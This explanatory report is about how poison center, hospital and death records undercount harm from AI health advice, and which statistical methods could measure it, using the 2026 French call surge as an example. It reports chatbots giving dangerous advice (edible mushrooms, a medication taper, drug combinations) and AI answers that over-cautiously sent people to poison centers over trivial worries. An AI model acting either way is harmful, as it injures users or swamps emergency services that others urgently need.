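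Surveys can also uncover missing cases, but people's answers can be badly incomplete. In a national household survey from 2000 and 2001, 16% of the poisoning episodes people described had involved a call to a poison center. That scales up to about 250,000 calls a year nationally, but the centers were recording nearly 2.3 million exposures a year. Most callers had presumably forgotten the call or didn't count a child's harmless mouthful as a poisoning. Researchers who follow up with chatbot users to look for injuries will face the same problem, and should ask about specific events soon after they happen.

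### The New Jersey children

In 2022, New Jersey emergency departments told the state's poison center about 1,436 children under six who had arrived after an unintentional exposure and whose families had not called the center first. Rutgers' *Calling the Poison Center Could Prevent Many ER Visits For Young Kids* describes a study of 348 of them, chosen at random. The researchers left out children whom a doctor, an urgent care center, a 911 dispatcher or an ambulance crew had sent to the hospital. Two toxicologists independently reviewed each case, using only what a parent could have said over the phone: the child's age, the suspected substance and a short description of what happened. They concluded that 38% of the children definitely did not need an emergency department and another 27% probably did not.

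Poison center data include these children because the hospitals called about them. The study would have missed any child whose hospital didn't call, so it cannot show how many cases go unreported. It shows that many parents make the first decision without consulting a poison center, and that most of the children's hospital visits were probably unnecessary. For the remaining 35%, about 120 children, the toxicologists could not rule out the need for a visit, and a chatbot's advice to stay at home might have done harm.

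The results closely match those of a 1983 study, *Effectiveness of a Regional Poison Center in Reducing Excess Emergency Room Visits*. According to its abstract, 63% of young children taken to emergency rooms for poisoning didn't need a hospital, and 95% of the families had not contacted the poison center first. Among all poisoning episodes, 44% of the parents who did not call went to an emergency room, compared with less than 1% of those who did.

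The New Jersey study's lead author advises parents not to rely on AI-generated answers, but his data provide almost no evidence about AI because OpenAI released ChatGPT only on November 30, 2022. The data are more useful as a baseline. Researchers could repeat the study with children from 2026 and ask the parents what they had consulted, to see whether the mix of needless and necessary visits had changed, though the new study would still include only families who went to a hospital.

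### Who is missing

The most obvious cases that poison centers miss are people who die quickly. In 2001, death certificates recorded 24,173 poisoning deaths, but the national survey of hospital discharges estimated only 3,770 deaths among patients admitted for poisoning. Most of the others probably died at home, in the street or in an emergency department. Someone who finds a body calls the police or an ambulance and has no reason to ask a poison center about treatment.

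Many people who use illegal drugs are missing from poison center data for the same reason, and their friends may be afraid to call anyone. *Poisoning Prevention, Treatment, and Detection as Public Health Investments* (Metz, Marsolais and colleagues, 2026) points out that the service is confidential, but a frightened friend may not know that. The RADARS System, a US program that monitors prescription drug abuse, reports that poison centers record only about 1% of deaths associated with prescription opioids. Among children, opioids are the most common substance in poisoning deaths on death certificates but the fourth most common in deaths recorded by poison centers. Sam Nelson died after combining Xanax, kratom and alcohol, and deaths like his rarely appear in poison center data, whether or not the person had asked a chatbot.

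Older adults are underrepresented too. People aged 70 and over make up 12% of the population served by US poison centers but 5.8% of the exposures, according to *National poison center statistics, 2024*. The centers record 285 exposures per 100,000 people in this age group, compared with 1,386 among those under 20. The gap is partly because small children often swallow things, but older people are also underrepresented among the seriously ill patients that centers help treat. In Illinois, people aged 60 or over made up 6% of the hospital patients treated with a poison center's help and 11% of a comparison group treated without it. The researchers chose the two groups to have the same mix of self-harm and broad types of substance. An older person's overdose can also look like ordinary illness, because confusion or a fall has many other possible causes.

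Language keeps some people from calling. The Institute of Medicine cites research showing that poison centers served Hispanic and Asian Americans relatively poorly, and says that improving access would require overcoming language and cultural barriers. Chatbots answer in dozens of languages, so people who find it hard to make a phone call in English may be especially likely to ask a chatbot instead. If so, harm from AI answers would be concentrated in a group that poison centers already hear from too rarely.

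Finally, some cases are missing because the doctor didn't need help. Hospitals generally call poison centers voluntarily, and a doctor who has treated dozens of acetaminophen overdoses knows the antidote. *Rapid Turnaround Time for Toxic Alcohol Testing*, a study based on poison center records, warns that clinicians may be less likely to report cases they consider uncomplicated. A new or strange poisoning, such as bromism, is more likely to lead to a call than a common one, so the records contain a disproportionate share of difficult cases. Poison centers may therefore detect harm from bizarre chatbot advice but undercount ordinary dosing errors.

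### Hospital codes and death certificates

Hospital billing records include patients whether or not anyone called a poison center. US hospitals use a version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) that separates three kinds of harm involving medicines. A poisoning code applies if the patient took the wrong drug or too much of the right one, an adverse effect code if the patient took the right drug correctly and fell ill anyway, and an underdosing code if the patient took less than prescribed. Underdosing would be the closest fit for the young woman with epilepsy whose parents say that ChatGPT planned a schedule for tapering off her medicine, so a researcher who searched only for poisonings would miss her case.

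The codes give little detail about what happened. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, an Australian study of hospital records, had no information on the dose, formulation or pack size of the paracetamol (acetaminophen) involved. Without the dose, nobody could compare what a patient took with what a chatbot recommended. The records also left out patients treated only in an emergency department and those who stayed at home. About 75% of people with dosing errors can safely stay at home.

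Some records are missing altogether. In *Undereporting of acute pesticide poisoning in Tanzania* (Lekei, Ngowi and London, 2016), 112 farmers said they had gone to a hospital for pesticide poisoning, but the researchers could trace only five of them in the records of the hospitals they named. US billing records are far more complete, but a hospital visit does not guarantee a usable record in any country.

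Death certificates cover nearly everyone who dies, including people who never reached a hospital. For some deaths, a medical examiner adds an autopsy, laboratory tests and a description of the scene, and might find a chatbot conversation open on a phone. But someone first has to suspect poisoning. *Assessment of Methylene Chloride–Related Fatalities in the United States, 1980-2018*, a study of deaths from a solvent used in paint strippers, explains that doctors may attribute a fatal heart problem to heart disease without recognizing that the solvent brought it on. Nobody had to report consumer deaths, and all those the researchers found had been in the news. Known deaths linked to chatbots have come to light in much the same way.

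### A national sample of emergency departments

The best existing US source of data on harm from medicines is probably NEISS-CADES (the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System–Cooperative Adverse Drug Event Surveillance project). At a national sample of about 60 hospitals, trained staff search emergency department charts for cases in which the doctor blamed a medicine. They record the drug, the patient's age and a short account of what happened. Because the hospitals are a random sample, researchers can weight each case to estimate the national total.

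*Characterization and preventability of adverse drug events* reports that this gave a rate of 4.0 emergency visits per 1,000 people per year for 2013 and 2014. An earlier study of antibiotics, *Drug-Related Hypersensitivity Reactions Leading to Emergency Department*, shows how the scaling works. It lists 6,614 sampled cases across 2004 and 2005 and a national estimate of 142,505 visits a year, so each sampled case represented about 43 visits.

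This system is a form of active surveillance, so it doesn't depend on anyone deciding to call. Staff can also record a chatbot's role in the written accounts, but only if the doctor noted it. The system covers medicines, not cleaning products or first aid, and its estimates of rare events are imprecise. If ten charts in a year showed that a patient had followed a chatbot's advice, the national estimate would be about 430 visits, and chance alone could easily make it half or twice as large.

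In Italy, monitors searched on a much larger scale. Over 12 years, they reviewed about 45 million emergency charts and found 61,855 cases of harm from medicines and vaccines, or 1.4 per 1,000 charts, according to *Italian Emergency Department Visits and Hospitalizations for Outpatients’ Adverse Drug Events*. This rate is not comparable with the American rate of 4.0, which is per 1,000 residents.

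### Reports of drug side effects

Drug regulators also collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies. These reports can reveal a danger that trials missed, but most side effects are never reported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had detected side effects independently and then checked how many had been reported. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarizes their results. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

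Even severe reactions often go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away. Doctors had reported only 4% of them to the national monitoring program. At one Australian hospital, by contrast, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report.

The reporting rate varies so much that nobody can reliably estimate the true total from the number of reports. If 94% of cases go unreported, each report represents about 17 cases. At 82% it represents fewer than 6, and at 98% it represents 50. Reports about AI advice would be rarer still, because the forms are for reporting suspected medicines. A doctor who thinks the medicine worked as expected and the patient took too much may see nothing to report.

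### Estimating the cases on no list

Capture–recapture estimates how many cases two incomplete lists both missed. *Using capture‐recapture methods to estimate influenza hospitalization incidence rates* traces the method to field studies in which biologists caught, marked and released some animals, then counted how many in a second catch were already marked. With poisonings, being on the first list serves as the mark.

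Suppose that a poison center knows of 200 cases in a region, the hospitals know of 150, and 30 people are on both lists.

| | On the hospital list | Not on the hospital list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the poison center list | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Not on the poison center list | 120 | unknown | unknown |
| Total | 150 | unknown | N |

The poison center knew about 30 of the 150 hospital patients, or 20%. If it was just as likely to know about everyone else, its 200 cases are also 20% of the total, N:

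30 ÷ 150 = 200 ÷ N

N = (200 × 150) ÷ 30 = 1,000

The two lists contain 320 different people, so the method implies that another 680 are on neither.

This simple formula tends to give too high an answer when the overlap is small, and it breaks down if nobody is on both lists, because it then divides by zero. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction in 1951:

N = (201 × 151) ÷ 31 − 1 ≈ 978

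The 95% confidence interval runs from about 700 to 1,256. It allows only for chance and is meaningful only if several assumptions hold:

- Both lists cover the same place, period and definition of a case. If one includes alcohol and the other does not, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.
- Staff match the people correctly. If they overlooked five of the 30 matches, the simple estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,200.
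- People do not differ in ways that affect their chance of being on both lists. If severe cases are more likely to be on each list, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.
- Being on one list does not change a person's chance of being on the other.

Poison center and hospital lists clearly break the last assumption, because hospitals call poison centers about their patients. Suppose that the true total is 1,000 and the two lists start out independent, as above. Hospital staff then call the poison center about 60 of the 120 patients it had not heard of. The poison center's list grows to 260 and the overlap to 90, and the simple estimate becomes:

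(260 × 150) ÷ 90 ≈ 433

The poison center now knows about more cases, but the estimated total has fallen by more than half. The additional matches make it look as if the center knows about 60% of all cases (90 of 150), when it knows about 26%.

Removing the calls from hospitals would not fully solve this, because the poison center's advice to the public also affects who goes to a hospital. The center sends some callers there, which makes the overlap larger, but it tells many others they can stay home, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. In the 1983 study of young children, parents who had called were far less likely to visit an emergency room than those who had not. With only two lists, researchers cannot tell which effect is stronger. A third list, such as ambulance records, would let them model some of the links between lists.

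Hmimou, Boukhorb and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the completeness of suicidal poisoning surveillance systems in Northwest Morocco*, used the two-list method on three years of data. The national poison center had 578 cases from the region, hospital registers had 286, and 40 appeared in both. The simple formula gives (578 × 286) ÷ 40, or about 4,133 cases, with a confidence interval from 3,548 to 4,718. By this estimate, the poison center recorded about 14% of the cases and the hospitals about 7%. Hmimou and colleagues call for more reporting by health professionals, so some of the center's cases probably came from hospitals, which would make 4,133 too low. Any matches the researchers missed would make it too high. The poison center almost certainly missed a large share of cases, but the true total could lie well outside the confidence interval.

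### Why AI cases need their own correction factor

A researcher could apply capture–recapture to AI harm by comparing poison center cases that mention a chatbot with hospital charts that mention one. But the estimate would leave out the people who matter most, those with no chance of appearing on either list. Suppose that, besides the 1,000 cases in the example, another 500 people believed a reassuring answer and stayed at home while they were ill. The estimate would still be 1,000 when the true number was 1,500, and researchers could not detect the error from the data.

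Harm that develops slowly can also go unrecognized. If doctors had overlooked the abnormal chloride result of the man who ate sodium bromide, his hospital record would probably have listed a psychosis, and a search of records for poisonings would have missed him. Someone who takes slightly too much acetaminophen every day for a week may have nausea and tiredness that a doctor at first mistakes for a viral infection.

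Even when doctors recognize the poisoning, hospital codes, like poison center codes, cannot record the source of the advice. Emergency doctors also have little reason to ask about the source once they know the substance and the dose, because the answer rarely changes the treatment.

Multiplying the AI cases that poison centers record by a factor from ordinary poisonings would undercount injuries if cases of false reassurance are reported less often than ordinary poisonings. If the centers learn of 40% of drug poisonings treated in emergency departments, as the National Capital Poison Center's higher estimate of missed cases implies, the factor is 2.5. Suppose that harmful instructions injure 100 people and false reassurance injures another 100. If a poison center learns of 40 cases in the first group, as it would for ordinary poisonings, but only five in the second, it records 45 cases, and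 the estimate is about 112 injuries instead of 200. If false reassurance had caused all 200 injuries, the center would have recorded ten cases, and the estimate would have been 25.

The factor also depends on severity, and would be about 33 for deaths if poison centers record 3% of them. It can also change over time, and the comparisons behind the National Capital Poison Center's estimates use calls from 2003 and 2011. Metz and colleagues, whose study America's Poison Centers paid for, found that requests for information have fallen sharply since the early 2010s, possibly because people now look online. If people have also become less willing to call after an exposure, an old factor would be too small. The factor corrects only for people who never contacted the center, so a researcher would have to correct separately for callers who did not mention the AI.

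A partial count can still be useful for comparisons if the share of cases it captures stays stable. In 29 states in 2006 and 2007, the number of poison center calls about methadone, an opioid, explained 77% of the variation between states in methadone deaths, according to *Using Poison Center Exposure Calls to Predict Methadone Poisoning Deaths*. The relationship held even though the callers were younger and more often female than the people who died, and only 1.6% of the calls ended in a recorded death. Nobody has measured this share for harm from AI advice, so we don't know whether it is stable.

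Emergency departments could provide a first measurement of the share of these poisonings that poison centers know about. Staff would ask every patient with a suspected poisoning whether they had consulted an AI, then look each one up in the poison center's records. If 1% had followed AI advice, 4,000 patients would include about 40 such cases. If the poison center knew about ten of them, its coverage would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 40%, and the correction factor for its counts would be between 2.5 and 7. The researchers would have to record which patients the hospital had called about, since those calls don't show whether a patient who trusted a chatbot would have called the center. The factor would apply only to people ill enough to go to a hospital.

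## What changes in call numbers can and cannot show

A trend in calls could reveal harm that individual records miss, because it does not depend on callers mentioning a chatbot. If AI answers led to enough poisonings, poison centers would record more exposures as AI use grew. In France, calls rose sharply in the summer of 2026, when Google added AI answers to its search results. But many of the extra callers were well, so the rise is poor evidence of injury.

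### The French surge

Google introduced AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, in France on July 23, 2026, according to Jérôme Langrand, the director of the Paris poison center. He told Agence France-Presse that calls then rose abruptly. RTL's *Les réponses toutes faites des résumés IA de Google* (2026), published two weeks after that date, describes the summaries as a current Google feature and promises readers a way back to the old style of search.

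Noovo Info, which carried the agency's report, gives the increases in calls for July and August, and a more recent figure for Marseille. *Pourquoi les centres antipoison sont submergés d'appels depuis plusieurs mois ?* (Korvaul, 2026) adds daily numbers for Toulouse.

| Center | July and August 2026 | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Bordeaux | +51% | |
| Lyon | +33% | |
| Toulouse | +22% | 250 to 300 calls a day, against about 100 normally |
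| Marseille | +78% | +140% by late November |
| Paris | | As much as +100% or more since July 23 |

The two Toulouse figures are hard to reconcile. A 22% rise would take a center from 100 calls a day to 122, not 250. Calls may have kept rising in the autumn, or the higher figure may describe the busiest days or include unanswered calls.

At least half of the Paris callers mention Google or a chatbot, and Langrand said that the AI had frightened some of them and given them the center's number. Besides the yogurt one day past its date, people asked about a salad that had contained a slug and, according to Korvaul, a crêpe left out of the refrigerator. Korvaul attributes the referrals to AI companies' fear of legal liability. This motive is plausible but a guess, though tests of AI answers can at least check how often they are over-cautious.

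These calls compete with urgent ones. Katharina Von Fabeck, director of the Marseille center, told the agency that the center has a single line, which emergency doctors also use when a patient in a coma needs an antidote. Only one staff member is on duty at night. In Paris, two doctors have already stopped working shifts, even though pharmacy and medical students have come in to help.

Waiting times can grow much faster than the number of calls. In the simplest queueing model, calls arrive at random and one person answers them. If that person can handle μ calls an hour and λ calls arrive, then

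average wait in hours = (λ ÷ μ) ÷ (μ − λ)

Suppose a call takes six minutes on average, so μ is 10 calls an hour. With four calls an hour, the average wait is 0.4 ÷ 6 of an hour, or four minutes. With eight calls an hour, it is 0.8 ÷ 2 of an hour, or 24 minutes. Doubling the calls makes the wait six times as long. In practice, some callers would hang up, which would shorten the queue but leave those people without advice.

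Centers could use their telephone logs to look for injuries from such delays, since the logs can show how long each hospital doctor waited and how many callers gave up. Noovo Info reports the fear of such injuries but no actual case.

On October 14, the association of French poison centers asked the health ministry for €2 million a year to handle the extra calls. The ministry's staff told the agency that they were studying solutions. The centers are considering a recorded greeting that would ask people without symptoms to call back during office hours, and they might also put more information on their websites. Belgium's center has changed its site, but a French doctor who does research on AI said it was too early to know whether this had worked. The doctor also wrote to Google, Mistral AI and the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude to ask them to improve their answers, but had received no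 reply by late November.

### More calls, the same number of injuries

Suppose a center takes 100 calls a day, five of them about serious poisonings. An AI answer engine then starts sending it another 100 people a day who are in no danger. Calls double and the share that are serious halves, but the number of people injured stays the same.

AI answers can also keep people from calling. Suppose 20 of the original 100 callers now ask an AI instead, and one of those 20 is seriously ill.

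| | Before | AI prompts 100 needless calls | AI also replaces 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a day | 100 | 200 | 180 |
| Serious poisonings recorded | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Serious share of calls | 5% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Serious poisonings that happened | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the last column, calls have risen by 80% and recorded serious poisonings have fallen by 20%, although the same number of people were poisoned. A researcher who saw only the center's records might conclude that AI answers had made people safer. If the AI had also caused a sixth poisoning in someone who never called, those records would not change.

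Some of the calls that AI prompts are worthwhile. The pregnant woman in New Jersey who took her husband's antidepressant called because an AI told her to. Her call probably reduced her risk, but it also added one exposure to the national total. Centre Antipoisons' *Rapport Annuel 2025* (2026), the annual report of Belgium's national poison center, says that some people whom AI platforms had sent to the center were right to call, while others were in no danger. A third group had read about poisoning on an AI platform and wanted an expert to confirm what they had read.

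Calls replaced by AI are harder to detect. Requests for information are the most likely to disappear, because someone who hasn't touched or swallowed anything has less reason to speak to a person. These requests fell by 21% in the United States between 2022 and 2024, but they had been falling since the early 2010s, and questions about Covid-19 were still declining. Requests are also falling in Belgium, where the Centre Antipoisons attributes the decline to its own website, social media and press coverage.

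Someone who asks an AI a question instead of calling a poison center may have to call later about a poisoning. UVA Health describes an older man in Japan who did not want to wait for a botanist's opinion on mushrooms he had picked. An AI told him they were edible, so he grilled and ate them and was vomiting within 30 minutes. In US records, such a case would appear as an exposure instead of a request for information. A shift from requests to exposures, with the total unchanged, would therefore be more worrying than the French surge.

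### Series that worried callers affect less

Calls from hospitals are a steadier measure because a doctor has usually examined the patient and decided that advice would help. Total contacts with US poison centers fell by about 13% between 2021 and 2022 as questions about the pandemic declined, while exposures reported from health care facilities hardly changed. In Belgium, health professionals made 9,367 of the 58,845 exposure calls in 2025 (16%), enough to track from month to month.

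The number of calls from hospitals can still be misleading. If AI answers send healthy people to emergency departments, some of those departments will call a poison center about them, and the number will rise without any extra injuries. It will fall if doctors start asking an AI instead of calling. It could also fall if worried callers block the line and doctors give up, even while the delay is hurting patients.

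Serious outcomes are better still for counting injuries. A frightening search result can make someone call about eating a yogurt, but it can't make the yogurt cause serious harm. In the French case, if the number of serious cases held steady while calls doubled, that would be good evidence that most of the extra calls came from needless worry. However, US exposures with moderate, major or fatal outcomes had been rising by roughly 4% a year for two decades by 2022, so comparing one year with the last would show an increase with or without AI. Recorded outcomes also depend on follow-up calls, and an exhausted team makes fewer of them, so a center might record fewer serious outcomes only because it had lost touch with more patients.

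Data from outside the poison centers provide a safer check. Anses' *Toxicovigilance Rapport d’activité 2025* (2026) describes how the French agency used such data for stings by wasps, hornets and bees. From 2014 to 2023, the centers took 6,022 calls about stings, while emergency departments recorded 179,141 visits. The calls alone were not enough to judge either stings or emergency visits. Only 1.5% of the calls, about 90, concerned severe cases, but hospitals admitted people for stings 18,213 times and treated 13% of them in intensive care. Together, the sources showed no rise or fall in stings and a slight rise in hospital admissions.

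Comparing calls with emergency visits for poisoning before and after July 2026 would be more useful than another percentage change in calls alone. If visits stayed level while calls doubled, the extra calls would mostly be over-referral. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

### Interrupted time series

The usual way to judge whether an event changed a series is an interrupted time series analysis. It uses the counts before the event to project what would have happened afterward, and compares that projection with what did happen. The simplest version is a regression:

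calls in week t = β0 + β1·t + β2·Dt + β3·(t − T)·Dt + et

| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| β0 | Weekly calls at the start of the series | 700 |
| β1 | Change per week before the launch | 1 |
| T | The week of the launch | 104 |
| Dt | 0 before the launch, 1 from then on | |
| β2 | Sudden jump at the launch | 300 |
| β3 | Extra change per week after the launch | 10 |
| et | The part of week t's count that the other terms do not explain | |

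With these values, the model projects 700 + 114 = 814 calls in week 114 without the launch and 814 + 300 + (10 × 10) = 1,214 with it. The estimated effect ten weeks after the launch is 400 extra calls a week, or 49% above the projection without it. A jump (β2) with no change of slope (β3) would suggest that people reacted at once, while a steeper slope would fit a feature that reached more users every week.

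Researchers often model the logarithm of the expected count instead, because calls tend to change by percentages. A β2 of 0.41 then means calls were multiplied by e^0.41, or about 1.51, which matches Bordeaux's 51% increase. Researchers also add terms for the day of the week, the season and holidays. Busy weeks tend to follow one another, so the errors (et) in nearby weeks tend to be similar. Ignoring this makes the confidence interval too narrow.

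### How well France fits the assumptions

No statistical analysis of the French surge appears to exist as of early December 2026. The published figures are raw percentages, and Noovo Info does not say which period the centers compared July and August with.

The raw numbers are enough to rule out chance. A center with 100 calls a day would receive about 6,200 in July and August. If calls arrive independently, the standard deviation of that total is its square root, about 79 calls, or 1.3%. The smallest reported increase, 22%, is about 17 times that. The gap between Toulouse's 22% and Marseille's 78% is also too large to be due to chance. Google's launch was national, so either people in the two regions responded very differently or something besides AI Overviews contributed to the gap, such as different ways of counting calls.

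The comparison period matters because calls are seasonal. Wasp stings bring calls from June to September, hornet stings from July to October, and Anses monitors mushroom poisonings from July to the end of the year. Stings account for only about 600 calls a year nationwide, too few to explain the surge, but holidays could matter more. People from all over France spend August on the coasts near Marseille and Bordeaux, and the centers in those two cities reported the largest summer increases. Most of this effect would cancel out if the centers compared July and August with the same months of 2025, but not if they compared them with the spring.

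The launch date affects the size of the estimate too. July and August have 62 days, and AI Overviews were available on only 40 of them. If the percentages cover both months in full and calls were normal until July 22, the increase after the launch must have been larger than the one reported:

increase after the launch = reported increase × 62 ÷ 40

This gives about 79% for Bordeaux, 51% for Lyon, 34% for Toulouse and 121% for Marseille. The Marseille figure is close to the 140% the center later reported, which fits a sudden jump better than a slow climb. Daily counts would settle the question, since a rise that began on July 10 could not have been caused by a feature launched on July 23.

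An interrupted time series also assumes that nothing else changed at the same time. OpenAI made its health feature in ChatGPT widely available in July 2026, so chatbots could account for part of the increase if people in France could use the feature. The surge also became news, and reports about trivial questions might make some people too embarrassed to call and remind others that the centers exist. If the centers introduce a recorded greeting, calls will probably fall, and an analysis that left out the greeting would wrongly attribute the drop to Google.

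Call numbers can be compared over time only if calls are counted the same way throughout. When a line is busy, people hang up and dial again, so counting attempts will exaggerate any increase in callers. Counting coded cases avoids this problem, but an overloaded team might leave its least important cases uncoded, which would hide some of the increase.

The callers' own accounts are the best reason to think AI was a major cause. In Paris, calls rose by as much as 100% or more. If they doubled, the additional calls would make up half the total, which matches the share of callers who mention Google or a chatbot. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because many people must have searched Google before calling in 2025 too. If a fifth of callers did so then, they would account for 20 of the 100 calls that mention Google or a chatbot in the invented example, where calls rise from 100 to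 200. The new AI answers could then explain 80 of the 100 additional calls. Nobody seems to have measured what share of callers searched Google first in 2025.

The timing, the callers' accounts and the change in their questions together make it likely that AI answers caused much of the surge, but the exact share is unknown. Anses could probably use the centers' shared records to produce weekly counts for each center, separate the public's calls from doctors' calls, and fit the regression to several years of data.

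### Comparing countries with different launch dates

Another country can show what might have happened in France without the launch. In a difference-in-differences analysis, researchers subtract the change in the comparison country from the change in the country they are studying:

effect = (France after − France before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose that calls rose from 100 to 180 a day in France and from 100 to 110 in a country without AI Overviews. The estimate is then 80 − 10 = 70 calls a day. The subtraction removes anything that affected both countries equally, such as a hot summer or the worldwide growth of ChatGPT. With many countries and launch dates, the same idea becomes a regression:

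calls in country c and month t = αc + γt + δ·Dct + ect

Here αc is country c's normal level, γt is the effect of anything that all countries experienced in month t, and Dct is 1 once AI Overviews are available in country c. The coefficient δ is the estimated effect of that availability, and ect is the unexplained remainder. In practice, researchers would again use logarithms or rates per resident, because ten more calls are a smaller relative increase in Germany than in Belgium.

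The comparison is valid only if calls in the two places would have moved in parallel without the launch. Researchers cannot test this directly, but they can check whether calls moved in parallel in the years before it. They can also repeat the analysis as if France's launch had taken place in July 2024 or July 2025. If a false date produces an "effect" of 30%, an effect of 40% at the real date is not very convincing.

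Google launched AI Overviews at different times in different countries, which should help when comparing call numbers. The feature reached US users in May 2024, and Google began introducing it in Belgium and several other European countries in March 2025. Neither country's annual totals show a rise close to the French surge. US human exposures were only 1.3% higher in 2024 than in 2022. In Belgium, exposure calls rose by 1.33% in 2025, to a record 58,845, according to Centre Antipoisons.

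These totals are strong evidence that AI summaries do not always overwhelm poison centers, but they don't rule out AI as the cause of the French surge. The product may have changed. An AI Overview from 2024 might have answered a question about old yogurt without giving a telephone number, while one from July 2026 might have given the number and a warning. If so, "launch" means something different in each country, and δ is an average of effects that have little in common. Google may also have gradually extended the summaries to more health questions or to more of Belgium's languages. A surge in the last few weeks of a year would barely alter that year's total.

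If AI Overviews were still pushing Belgian calls up in the summer of 2026, subtracting Belgium's change from France's would remove part of the effect the researcher wanted to measure. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that regressions like the one above automatically include such comparisons when launch dates are staggered. Researchers can avoid this by using only countries that have not yet had a launch as comparisons, but few were left in Europe by July 2026 because France was one of the last.

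A comparison within France avoids some of these difficulties. AI Overviews should affect calls from the public far more than calls from doctors, so doctors' calls can serve as the comparison. Suppose public calls rise from 85 to 170 a day and doctors' calls from 15 to 16. Public calls have doubled while doctors' calls have grown by 7%, so the launch multiplied public calls by about 1.9 (2 ÷ 1.07). Researchers could also compare questions about food with calls about carbon monoxide, if they allowed for the different seasonal patterns. These comparisons would show how many additional calls AI answers had prompted, but not whether anyone had been injured.

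### Disinfectants, ivermectin and diphenhydramine

Sudden changes in public information have shown up in poison center data before. In the first three months of 2020, as Covid-19 spread, US centers received 45,550 exposure calls about cleaners and disinfectants. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that this was 20.4% more than in the same months of 2019, and that daily calls rose steeply from the beginning of March.

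On April 23, 2020, President Donald Trump wondered aloud at a televised briefing whether injecting disinfectant might treat COVID-19. Over the next 18 hours, New York City's poison center handled 30 cases involving bleach, Lysol and other cleaners, compared with 13 in the same period a year earlier. Calls about these products had already been rising for weeks, so the comparison with 2019 is a poor test of whether the remark caused the increase, though many people blamed it. If New York's calls had already doubled, the center would have expected 26 cases in those 18 hours, and 30 would not be unusual. A comparison with the previous two weeks would have been more informative.

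Belgium provides a rough control for the effect of the US president's medical advice, which most Belgians presumably weren't following. Centre Antipoisons still received a very large number of calls about disinfecting products, particularly hand gels, in 2020 and 2021. People had bought more disinfectant and were using it more often, so accidents increased. Any study of AI advice about cleaning products would also need sales figures, to separate the effect of the advice from that of greater use.

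Cases involving ivermectin, a drug for parasites that many people took for Covid-19 without good evidence that it worked, rose much more proportionally. The CDC reported that US calls about exposures to it were three times their pre-pandemic level in January 2021 and five times that level in July. Temple, Hoang and Hendrickson reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that Oregon's poison center received 21 calls about ivermectin that August, up from an average of one every four months in 2020. Six of the 21 people involved were hospitalized.

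These records could link the calls to the belief that ivermectin worked against Covid-19, because people explained why they had taken it. Few people in Oregon had reason to take ivermectin before the pandemic, so when a caller had swallowed a livestock product to prevent Covid-19, there was little doubt that this belief was the cause. But the records could not show whether the belief came from a website, a radio host or a relative.

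The increase in calls also understates how much use grew. By mid-August 2021, US pharmacies were filling about 88,000 ivermectin prescriptions a week, 24 times the pre-pandemic number. Calls had risen only about fivefold a few weeks earlier, so calls per prescription had probably fallen, although prescription data leave out people who bought veterinary products at farm stores. The rise in calls did not mean that taking the drug had become more dangerous. Similarly, a rise in calls about AI advice would not mean that following it had become more dangerous if the number of people who followed it grew faster than the number of poisonings.

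Teenagers' calls to poison centers involving diphenhydramine, the allergy medicine sold as Benadryl, more than doubled in the first five months of 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Benadryl abuse calls among teens more than double in early 2026*. Officials could not confirm that social media caused the rise, although US regulators had warned in 2020 about a TikTok "challenge" in which teenagers took large doses of the drug to hallucinate.

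The surveillance system detected the rise within months, as intended, but it could not identify the cause because nobody had recorded where the teenagers got the idea. Chatbots are another possible source, because Sam Nelson's last conversation with ChatGPT included an offer to discuss adding Benadryl, but there is no evidence that they contributed to this rise. A shortage of another drug or a fashion within a few schools might produce the same rise.

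Exposure calls often rise for reasons unrelated to AI, as Belgian figures show. In 2025, calls about acetaminophen rose by 13.6% and calls about food supplements by 22.2%. Calls about diabetes drugs rose by 30.8%, largely because people were taking them to lose weight. Acetaminophen calls had risen by 51% over five years, so the increase began before most people had heard of ChatGPT. A researcher who looked only at the 2025 rise might miss this and blame chatbots for wrong doses.

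### The reporting odds ratio

When drug regulators know how many reports a drug has but not how many people took it, they can look for suspicious patterns by checking whether a particular side effect makes up a larger share of the reports about that drug than of the reports about all other drugs. If poison centers' records had a field for AI advice, the same calculation could compare records in which someone followed AI advice with all other records.

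Suppose a group of centers has 20,000 such records, 1,000 of them flagged for AI advice before the exposure. The group wants to know whether dangerous mixtures of cleaning products are unusually common among the flagged records.

| | Cleaning mixture | Any other exposure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice before the exposure | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| No AI advice | 200 | 18,800 | 19,000 |

The odds of a cleaning mixture are 30 to 970 among the flagged records and 200 to 18,800 among the rest. Dividing the first by the second gives the reporting odds ratio:

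(30 × 18,800) ÷ (970 × 200) = 564,000 ÷ 194,000 ≈ 2.9

The uncertainty depends mostly on the smallest number in the table. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is

√(1/30 + 1/970 + 1/200 + 1/18,800) ≈ 0.20

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.0 to 4.3. Because the whole interval is above 1, chance is an unlikely explanation, and someone should read the 30 records.

The ratio can help identify problems, for example by showing that AI advice goes wrong more often with cleaning products than with medicines, relative to other sources of advice. It cannot measure the total amount of harm. A ratio of 2.9 also does not mean that AI users are 2.9 times as likely to poison themselves with gas, because nobody knows how many people asked an AI about cleaning and came to no harm. The ratio can also rise if flagged records contain fewer exposures of other kinds.

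The result would also depend on how specialists used the AI field. If they asked about chatbots mainly when an exposure seemed unusual, unusual exposures would be overrepresented among the flagged records, and the ratio would be too high. To avoid this, centers would have to ask about AI in the same way for every substance and exclude records in which nobody had asked.

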